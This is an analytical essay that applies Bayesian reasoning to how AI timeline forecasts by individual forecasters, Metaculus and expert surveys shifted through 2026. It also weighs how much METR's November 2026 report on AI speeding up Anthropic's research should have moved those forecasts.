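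The last column converts each of Kokotajlo's medians into a probability of AGI by a fixed date, which the tests in the earlier sections require. The conversion assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. His own distributions had other shapes, so the figures are only rough.

His median stayed at 2027 for two years after he joined OpenAI in late 2022, but he must have updated during that time. Two years without AGI would have cut the implied chance from 71% to about 60%. For the chance to reach 81% instead, he needed favourable evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.

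In 2025 his median moved about three and a half years later. The passing of a year explains one of those years, on the table's assumption. He attributed the first step mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He said he probably found it convincing because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. By November he was saying things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

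The record does badly on the movement test. The squared changes in the last column add up to 0.18. A calibrated forecaster's uncertainty should fall by that same amount on average, but his rose from 0.13 to 0.23. However, half of the 0.18 comes from a single step in 2020, when the milestone also changed. The November 2020 statement was about a "point of no return", which might come before AGI. One forecaster's record would also need to show several times as much movement to be strong evidence of a bad habit.

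The path of Kokotajlo's forecasts is more surprising. A calibrated forecaster at 15% has at most a 19% chance of ever reaching 81%, and then at most a 38% chance of falling back to 50%, so the chance of doing both is at most 7%. That would be mildly suspicious in someone picked at random, but Kokotajlo is well known partly because he moved early. Many people forecast AI, so a few will follow unlikely paths without having made any mistake.

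### The jump that didn't come in 2025

Ryan Greenblatt also lengthened his timelines in 2025, although AI was progressing faster than usual. In his August review for Redwood Research, he estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer record. He suspected that the speed-up might have been a one-time bump from OpenAI's o3 model.

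He had thought it plausible that companies would greatly scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), in which case models might already have been completing eight-hour tasks half the time. They weren't, so he cut his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He told a reader of Redwood Research (2025) that most of the cut reflected the year as a whole, and that the release of GPT-5 only prompted him to write it up.

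Conservation of expected evidence requires a cut like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that he had given the jump a one-in-three chance, and that seeing it would have taken him to 45%. His original 25% was then an average:

1/3 × 45% + 2/3 × 15% = 25%

Without the jump, he has to go to 15%, even if progress was faster than in any earlier year.

His reasoning about 2029 also shows how a measured trend becomes a timeline. He thought full automation by then would probably require models that could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. To get there, the length of tasks models could do would have to double every 96 days, and he expected it to double about every 170. He gave models a 25% chance of reaching that level in time. Even if they did, he thought automating research engineering would probably take substantially more than another year, and the rest of AI research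 would still have to be automated after that.

By March 2026 he was just under 30%. Each of his two revisions took about one bit of evidence, but they went in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. A single update from 25% to 29% would take a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. A long series of such reversals would suggest that he was overreacting, but two changes are far too few to tell.

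### New data, new models and new definitions

Much of the apparent reaction to AI news in published timelines comes from changes in how forecasters calculate. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. Two of his three reasons were corrections to the group's forecasting model and early results from its replacement. The third, and the only one that was news about AI, was METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced developers down.

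The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, shortened timelines instead. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier.

The group changed two important inputs. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

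A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. The record 80% time horizon that April was 1.5 hours. With 2,000 working hours in a year, it would have to double about 12 times to reach three years, or 10.4 times to reach one. At a steady pace, the faster doubling cuts the wait by 18 months and the lower requirement by another six, so perhaps a quarter of the revision came from a new opinion about what the milestone requires. The group's actual model lets the pace change, and Kokotajlo's median moved by about 18 months in all.

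The doubling time became shorter partly because METR switched to a new version of its measurements, which showed a faster trend, and reanalysed old results. The new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic only continued the fast trend that began in 2024.

The group also gave some weight to company researchers who kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI would soon automate AI research. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that date. The researchers' predictions therefore have to count slightly in its favor.

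In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added two new ways to forecast the Automated Coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

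Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. The result doesn't depend much on the required uplift, since raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The group found it much harder to say what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

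The estimate of today's uplift is the weaker input. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4 in an internal survey, while a METR study found one between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because of who was willing to take part. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between these and other estimates.

The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave quite similar dates, so the group said its timelines had hardly changed but it felt somewhat more confident. A forecaster can reasonably become more confident without changing the date, because better evidence may narrow a distribution without moving its middle. But the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be, because these three feed into one model, the same people chose the inputs, and better AI raises all three measures.

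Whether the forecasts "hardly changed" also depends on the scale. Kokotajlo's median moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, which cut the remaining wait by about a third. Lifland's moved from mid-2030 to January 2030. Some of the change may not reflect news, because from August the forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, the forecasters hadn't agreed on whether to allow for government action or other slowdowns.

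Kokotajlo and Lifland also still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070. They share a model and most of their evidence, so more benchmark results probably won't make their forecasts converge soon.

Other close followers of AI moved by similar amounts. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) that his timeline to AGI had shortened by about a year by July. He sorted the year's evidence by whether it had surprised him. Time horizons were doubling every four months, which impressed him but didn't change his timeline because he had expected it. An original result in mathematics left him unsure. AI's continued trouble with messy tasks, such as running a shop, lengthened his timeline.

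Five developments shortened his timeline. Useful AI agents arrived about a year early, revenue grew very quickly, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, Anthropic's Mythos model was about three months ahead of trend, and AI turned out to be cheaper to run on long tasks than he had believed. The first three overlap a lot, because the same coding agents attracted the customers and did the research work. The last partly corrected a mistake he made in January, when he lengthened his timeline because of those costs. A one-year shift seems about right, given that the five reasons are not all independent.

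### Crowds and surveys

Forecasts by large groups also shifted to much earlier dates, though by fewer years than Kokotajlo's. Metaculus has two long-running questions, one about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about "general" AI, which also requires robotic skills. In early 2020, the forecast for weakly general AI was about 2051. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that this forecast later reached January 2026, and that the one for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year.

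The Metaculus crowd's forecast for weakly general AI moved from very late dates to January 2026, which was too early. That date passed, and the forecast moved later. Earlier in 2026 it was June 2028, and by October it was September 2027.

Metaculus's median date for general AI barely moved between December 2024, when it was 2031, and October 2026, when it was November 2030, with a middle range from March 2028 to October 2036. But nearly two years without general AI should have pushed the median later. If the crowd gives each remaining year the same chance, keeping the date where it was took evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, or a little under one bit.

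Surveys of AI researchers show that timelines shortened suddenly in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. Their combined answer, assuming that science continues without disruption, was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. In a survey 14 months earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

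If the yearly chance is constant, the researchers' new forecast implies about a 66% chance by 2060, up from 50%. That increase corresponds to about one bit of evidence, over a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. For a question that resolves in 37 years, the typical change over 14 months would be about 9 percentage points, so a 16-point change is large but not absurd.

Some of the shift may not come from people changing their minds. AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in 2022 and 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), but it recruited respondents from six publication venues in 2023 and only two in 2022. The results also depend on how the answers are analysed. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine thousands of curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski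 (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

The wording of the question matters more than any of this. Sandkühler and colleagues got a 50% date of 2047 when they asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, but 2116 when they asked when all occupations would become fully automatable. The second date is 69 years later, although machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job.

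The latest figures before November 2026 therefore have to be read with their milestones:

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, by October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| Metaculus, by October 2026 | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 |
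| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI for non-physical work, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 2116 |

It is better to ask the same people the same question twice, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with 264 experts and superforecasters, nine months apart. The question was about AI's impact by 2040, not an arrival date. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Over those nine months of rapid AI progress, about three quarters of the participants moved by no more than one point, 15% went up by more than that, and 11% went down by more than that.

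### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of short-term predictions with the results in October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

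Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, included his own forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
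| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these in September 2026, and AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

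Not every forecast was too slow. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Most of these misses have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence that forecasters are badly calibrated than they appear. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older trend. He often put his forecasts about halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, and by his count three or four of his early figures were too low, while about three were on track.

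Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of forecasters gave the faster trend a 30% chance of continuing. They answer ten questions. If the trend continues, each result has a 90% chance of beating their median, and if it doesn't, each has a 33% chance. The overall chance for each question is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.33, or about 50%, which is what a median should have. If the ten results were independent, the chance that all of them would beat the median would be 1 in 1,024. Because they share a trend, it is

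0.3 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.33¹⁰ ≈ 10%

If sluggish forecasters would miss all ten questions half the time, the misses favour sluggishness by about 5 to 1. Treating the questions as independent would give 512 to 1.

The same problem weakens more formal scoring. Metaculus once analysed its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on which the crowd's accuracy score was 0.207. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd did worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the record couldn't rule out perfect calibration. The simulation treated the questions as independent. If many of them depended on the same trend, luck would affect the score more, and the record would be weaker evidence about the crowd's calibration.

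Todd's ranking of the groups has a related weakness. When progress is fast, the people who expected the most progress score best, whether or not they had good reasons. Company leaders might have come last if progress had stalled. The ranking shows who was closest in this period, but we would also need results from a slow period to tell who adjusts best to the evidence.

### Slow forecasters or a fast world?

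The long shift towards earlier dates could mean that forecasters were too slow to learn, or that they were well calibrated and AI progress happened to be faster than anyone could reasonably have expected. A March 2026 statement by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, fits the second explanation. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Wiblin, that the world was around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2021. If that means progress was faster than in nine tenths of the futures he had imagined, he should have shortened his timelines a great deal since then. But he need not have made a mistake in 2021, because a calibrated forecaster will be this surprised one time in ten.

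Surveying more people doesn't help much, because they all saw the same AI progress. If that progress was a one-in-ten surprise, it surprised thousands of respondents at once.

Forecasters' reasons for changing their timelines are more informative than the direction of the changes. In 2021 Lifland's median was about 2060, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards short timelines. In July 2022 he moved to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, which is a normal response to new data. But he told readers of the AI Futures Project that he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Only good arguments from them would have justified the move, and he could have learned most of those earlier.

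The reversals of 2025 suggest that at least the people who follow AI most closely don't update too slowly. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt lengthened their timelines within months of seeing that progress was slower than they had thought possible, and shortened them again when new models did better. If they make a mistake, they are more likely to update too much than too little.

The larger panels seem to expect slower progress. By April 2026, time horizons had been doubling about every four months for nearly two years. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to only 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies doubling about every seven months, which was the pace before mid-2024. Doubling every four months would have given more than six hours, close to Todd's forecast.

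This miss is better evidence of sluggishness than the ones from early 2025, because this time the experts had already seen the faster trend last a year. But it is only one question, and they may have had good reason for caution. The best models were reaching the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so some experts may have expected the published figure to stall even if the models kept improving.

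## Was the November 2026 revision one strong observation or a year of weak ones?

The revision reflected both, and the balance depends on how much a forecaster had already believed what AI companies said about themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of help from AI. Over the next two weeks, several well-known forecasters moved their timelines much earlier. Forecasters who had dismissed the companies' claims could fairly treat METR's estimate as strong new evidence, but it mostly confirmed the views of those who had taken the claims seriously.

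### What METR found

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, but did not try out the unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

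It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most, but not all, of METR's team accepted this conclusion.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been rather slow before late 2025, which may make the later rise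 look steeper than it was.

With models from all developers included, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would give more reason to trust the higher figure.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

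### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

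For an outsider, the observation is METR's conclusion. Its likelihood ratio depends on how often METR would reach that conclusion if AI were greatly speeding up research, and how often it would if AI were not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR was implying that its case was stronger with the redacted evidence included. He may be right, but METR had already used that evidence to reach its conclusion, so a reader who updates on the conclusion and then updates again because the best evidence is secret counts that evidence twice.

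The redactions are less of a problem than a company's choice of which successes to announce, because Anthropic did not control what METR concluded. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, which leaves some room for selection.

### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work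 would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the largest single influence.

This update was much larger for Lifland than for Kokotajlo. If the chance was constant over time, Kokotajlo's 50% implied about 33% by the end of 2027. If "probably" means 60%, he needed a likelihood ratio of about 3 to get there. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, would arrive before June 2027. If that put the Superhuman AI Researcher at about 15% by the end of 2027, he needed a ratio of 5.7, or 2.5 bits, just to reach 50%. A calibrated forecaster at 15% has at most a 30% chance of ever reaching 50%, so a move this large is unusual but not absurd.

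The group had reason to be surprised. It estimated that METR's figures implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which is about what remains of METR's 1.9 if only 80% of the increase above 1 is counted. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The *AI 2027* scenario does not reach that pace until five months later.

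### Filtering the model's runs

The group's model simulates many possible futures, each with different values for unknown quantities. To use METR's estimate, the group didn't change the model but kept only the runs in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched the estimate. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This filtering applies Bayes' rule, because it removes the runs that are inconsistent with the observation and preserves the relative weights of the rest.

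The group then added a second condition, that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. This made the forecast later, because most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May and so were growing faster.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. If the part of the speed-up above 1 grows exponentially, going from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November means doubling every 3.3 months, while going from 0.1 to 0.7 means doubling every 2.1 months. If the milestone needed a tenfold speed-up (a threshold chosen only for this example), the first path would take another 12 months and the second only 8, even though both are at 0.7 in November.

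### Is 1.7 a fact?

Filtering treats METR's estimate as correct, but METR was much less sure of it. The table shows what AI's own contribution would be at different overall speed-ups, including the case where AI caused only half of the gain.

| Overall speed-up | AI's contribution, if it caused 80% of the gain | If it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
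| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 2.6 | 2.0 |

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Much of the top half of the table is consistent with that.

A more careful method would keep every run and weight each one by how likely METR's estimate would be if that run were true. The figures below are made up, except for the 4%.

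| True AI speed-up | Model's probability beforehand | Chance that METR's figures would imply about 1.7 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 or more | 4% | 60% | 21% |
| About 1.4 | 16% | 30% | 43% |
| About 1.15 or less | 80% | 5% | 36% |

Strict filtering puts all the probability in the top row, while weighting puts only a fifth of it there, because a noisy measurement that indicates something very unlikely is often wrong.

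The group could reply that the 4% was a mistake. If the three rows had started at 25%, 25% and 50%, the top one would end at 60%. This is reasonable, but the higher starting point can't come from METR's report alone. It has to come from reasons that already existed in August, and those are the year of weaker evidence. A forecaster who argues this should also be wary of the surviving runs, since they come from the same model. The group did look for what had gone wrong with the model, and said its analysis was highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Its overall forecasts also drew on several simpler methods, most of which gave later dates than February.

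### A revelation or a late repair?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's main argument is that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling the researchers' output. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If better methods used to supply between half and two thirds of it, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total on their own. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using 2 to 3 times. Better methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

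pace of new methods = √labour × √experiment compute

so with compute fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find, and they run out sooner when progress is fast, which leads Cotra to a final guess of about 10.

Anthropic's staff reported that internal models made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match for the estimate of about 10. This is a weak check because the 12 comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra also says the true figure could be substantially above or below 10, so many poll results would have seemed to match.

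Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made only minor updates. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he wrote that many of the revisions "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". He asked what people had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

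His question puts conservation of expected evidence in plain words. A forecaster who gave the milestone a 30% chance by the end of 2027, and was 80% sure that METR would find roughly this, could raise that chance to at most 37.5% after seeing the result. The AI Futures Project's 4% shows that it was surprised. This limit doesn't apply to people who were surprised, and the issue for them is whether they should have expected the result.

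### What the companies had already said

Anthropic had already reported several signs that AI was speeding up its work before METR published. It said that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. According to Brinsa, it acknowledged in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, though not yet doubled its pace. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September documentation for Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the documentation for a Haiku model, using the same index as METR. METR got 1.9 by adding newer internal models, so its figure added only a little to what was known about the index. A few days before METR published, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for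 dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of progress due to AI.

There were good reasons to discount the early claims. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. On *wunan's Shortform*, one reader didn't believe an earlier document's median self-reported uplift of 2 for heavy users. METR's study of experienced developers had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

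By autumn these objections were weaker. The slope of an index of test scores doesn't depend on how productive anyone feels. And at least once, Anthropic's public statement was more cautious than its private one. Brinsa reports that the private version of the August document had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

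Outsiders couldn't update on the 1.97 figure while it was private. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the evidence existed months before the revisions. Mowshowitz is right about the public part of that evidence, but much of it wasn't public.

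### The sceptics' explanations

Some critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI was the reason. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), on LessWrong, argued after METR's report that the cause might be large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced such training, and nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. On this account, each company doubled its pace once, at a different time, and the frontier is not now moving four times as fast as before 2024.

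Earlier work makes this more plausible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast in October 2026, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. A late doubling from reasoning models should leave a steeper but straight trend, while AI that speeds up its own development should make the trend keep steepening.

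dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and proposed that the Mythos model brought a single jump, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. That fits the points quite well. METR's data do count against a jump with no lasting change in pace, but a forecaster who extrapolates 1.9 may be projecting part of a one-off gain into the future.

Computing power for experiments could explain another part. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Making progress 2.5 times as fast would require 5.3 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed. If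 both grew together, each would only have to reach 2.5 times its original level, and compute would supply 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. In Tadepalli's full calculation, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This matters for timelines because a company can't keep multiplying its computing power as easily as it can copy an AI researcher.

Ramez Naam doubts that progress on tests carries over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of AI's time horizon with what OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. An extrapolation from capability scores gives the best models of 1 September an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the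 forecasts implied.

This is a serious challenge to any date based on extrapolated time horizons, but less of one to METR's finding, which concerns well-specified tasks and the pace of improvement at another company. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and Naam calls its redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

Someone who accepts the sceptics' account of the cause still has reason to update. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI adds research labour, labour adds to the total research effort, and effort produces better AI. If AI added less labour than METR thinks, but progress sped up anyway, then a given amount of effort must be producing more progress than expected. Davidson updated strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion",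 in which progress keeps accelerating after AI has automated the research. Computing power for experiments could still become the bottleneck later.

### How strong was the report?

The report's likelihood ratio must be calculated conditional on the earlier statements. Here, "a large speed-up" means that AI is making research at least one and a half times as fast. As an illustration, suppose the chance of a large speed-up at this stage is 50% if timelines are short and 10% if they are long. Suppose also that companies say there is a large speed-up 90% of the time when it is real, and that METR has a 70% chance of reaching its conclusion if the speed-up is real and a 10% chance if it isn't.

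The remaining question is how often companies would say the same thing if there were no real speed-up. The table compares three readers who each start with a 50% probability of short timelines.

| How often companies would say it anyway | Ratio for their statements | Ratio for METR's report, given the statements | Probability of short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the statements are worthless) | 1 | 2.5 | 50%, then 50%, then 71% |
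| 30% | 1.67 | 2.2 | 50%, then 63%, then 79% |
| 5% (the statements are nearly reliable) | 3.5 | 1.3 | 50%, then 78%, then 82% |

For a reader in the bottom row, METR's report adds four or five points, as it did for Mowshowitz, who had made his major updates earlier. For a reader in the top row, it adds 21 points and could reasonably be called the most important news of the year. Both readers apply Bayes' rule correctly but disagree about the companies' honesty and competence, which affects when they update more than it affects their final estimates.

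The middle row seems closest to what the record supported by late September. That reader gets 0.7 bits from the companies and 1.1 bits from METR, so the METR report provides about 60% of the total. If that reader ignored the companies all year and then went from 50% to 79% in one week of November, they would reach the right probability, but 13 of the 29 points should have come earlier.

On the same figures, the middle reader would have reached 83% instead of 79% if Anthropic had redacted nothing and outsiders had become certain of a large speed-up. As with any common cause, certainty about the speed-up can't multiply the odds by more than the speed-up's own likelihood ratio, which here is 50% over 10%, or 5. Full publication would be more useful to people who doubt METR's judgement, and more useful still if it showed how the speed-up is changing.

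### An improbable result needs a rival

A low probability counts against a model only if some alternative gave the same result a higher one, so the AI Futures Project's "less than 4%" is not overwhelming evidence by itself. If the 4% were exact and a slower version of the model had given a speed-up of 1.7 only a 1% chance, learning that it had happened would favour Kokotajlo's version by 4 to 1, even though his version thought it very unlikely. The same result would favour someone who had believed the companies and given it 40% over Kokotajlo by 10 to 1.

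The model's 4% was also for a speed-up caused by AI, whereas the clearest public observation from METR is that the slope of an index roughly doubled. If that doubling is, say, 60% likely when AI is accelerating research and also 60% likely when a company is late to reasoning training, its likelihood ratio is 1. The slope then can't help anyone choose between nostalgebraist's explanation and Cotra's, however precisely METR measures it. The evidence that could is whatever led METR to its 80%, and outsiders have to trust METR about that. The slope is still evidence against a third view, that nothing has changed.

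### Six methods, one company

Lifland and colleagues checked their filtered model against five other ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | February 2027 | METR's estimate, read as 1.7 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress, with settings informed by the filtered model |
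| Research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Capabilities index and, for the later date, staff reports |
| Share of research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own graph |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that software progress can feed on itself |
| Trend in staff-reported uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff reports |

The dates agree fairly well, but most of the inputs come from inside Anthropic, and several methods use the same ones. If staff exaggerate their uplift, that would distort two of the rows, and if the index overstates Anthropic's recent pace, that would distort three. If the errors of the six methods have a typical correlation of 0.6, which is only a guess, the six together would be worth 1.5 independent methods. The agreement is more impressive, though, because several of the methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their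 dates could be too late.

Benjamin Todd also extrapolated Anthropic's task data, and estimated that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that this agrees with other methods. But the extrapolation repeats the evidence in the fourth row of the table, so the agreement adds nothing to that evidence.

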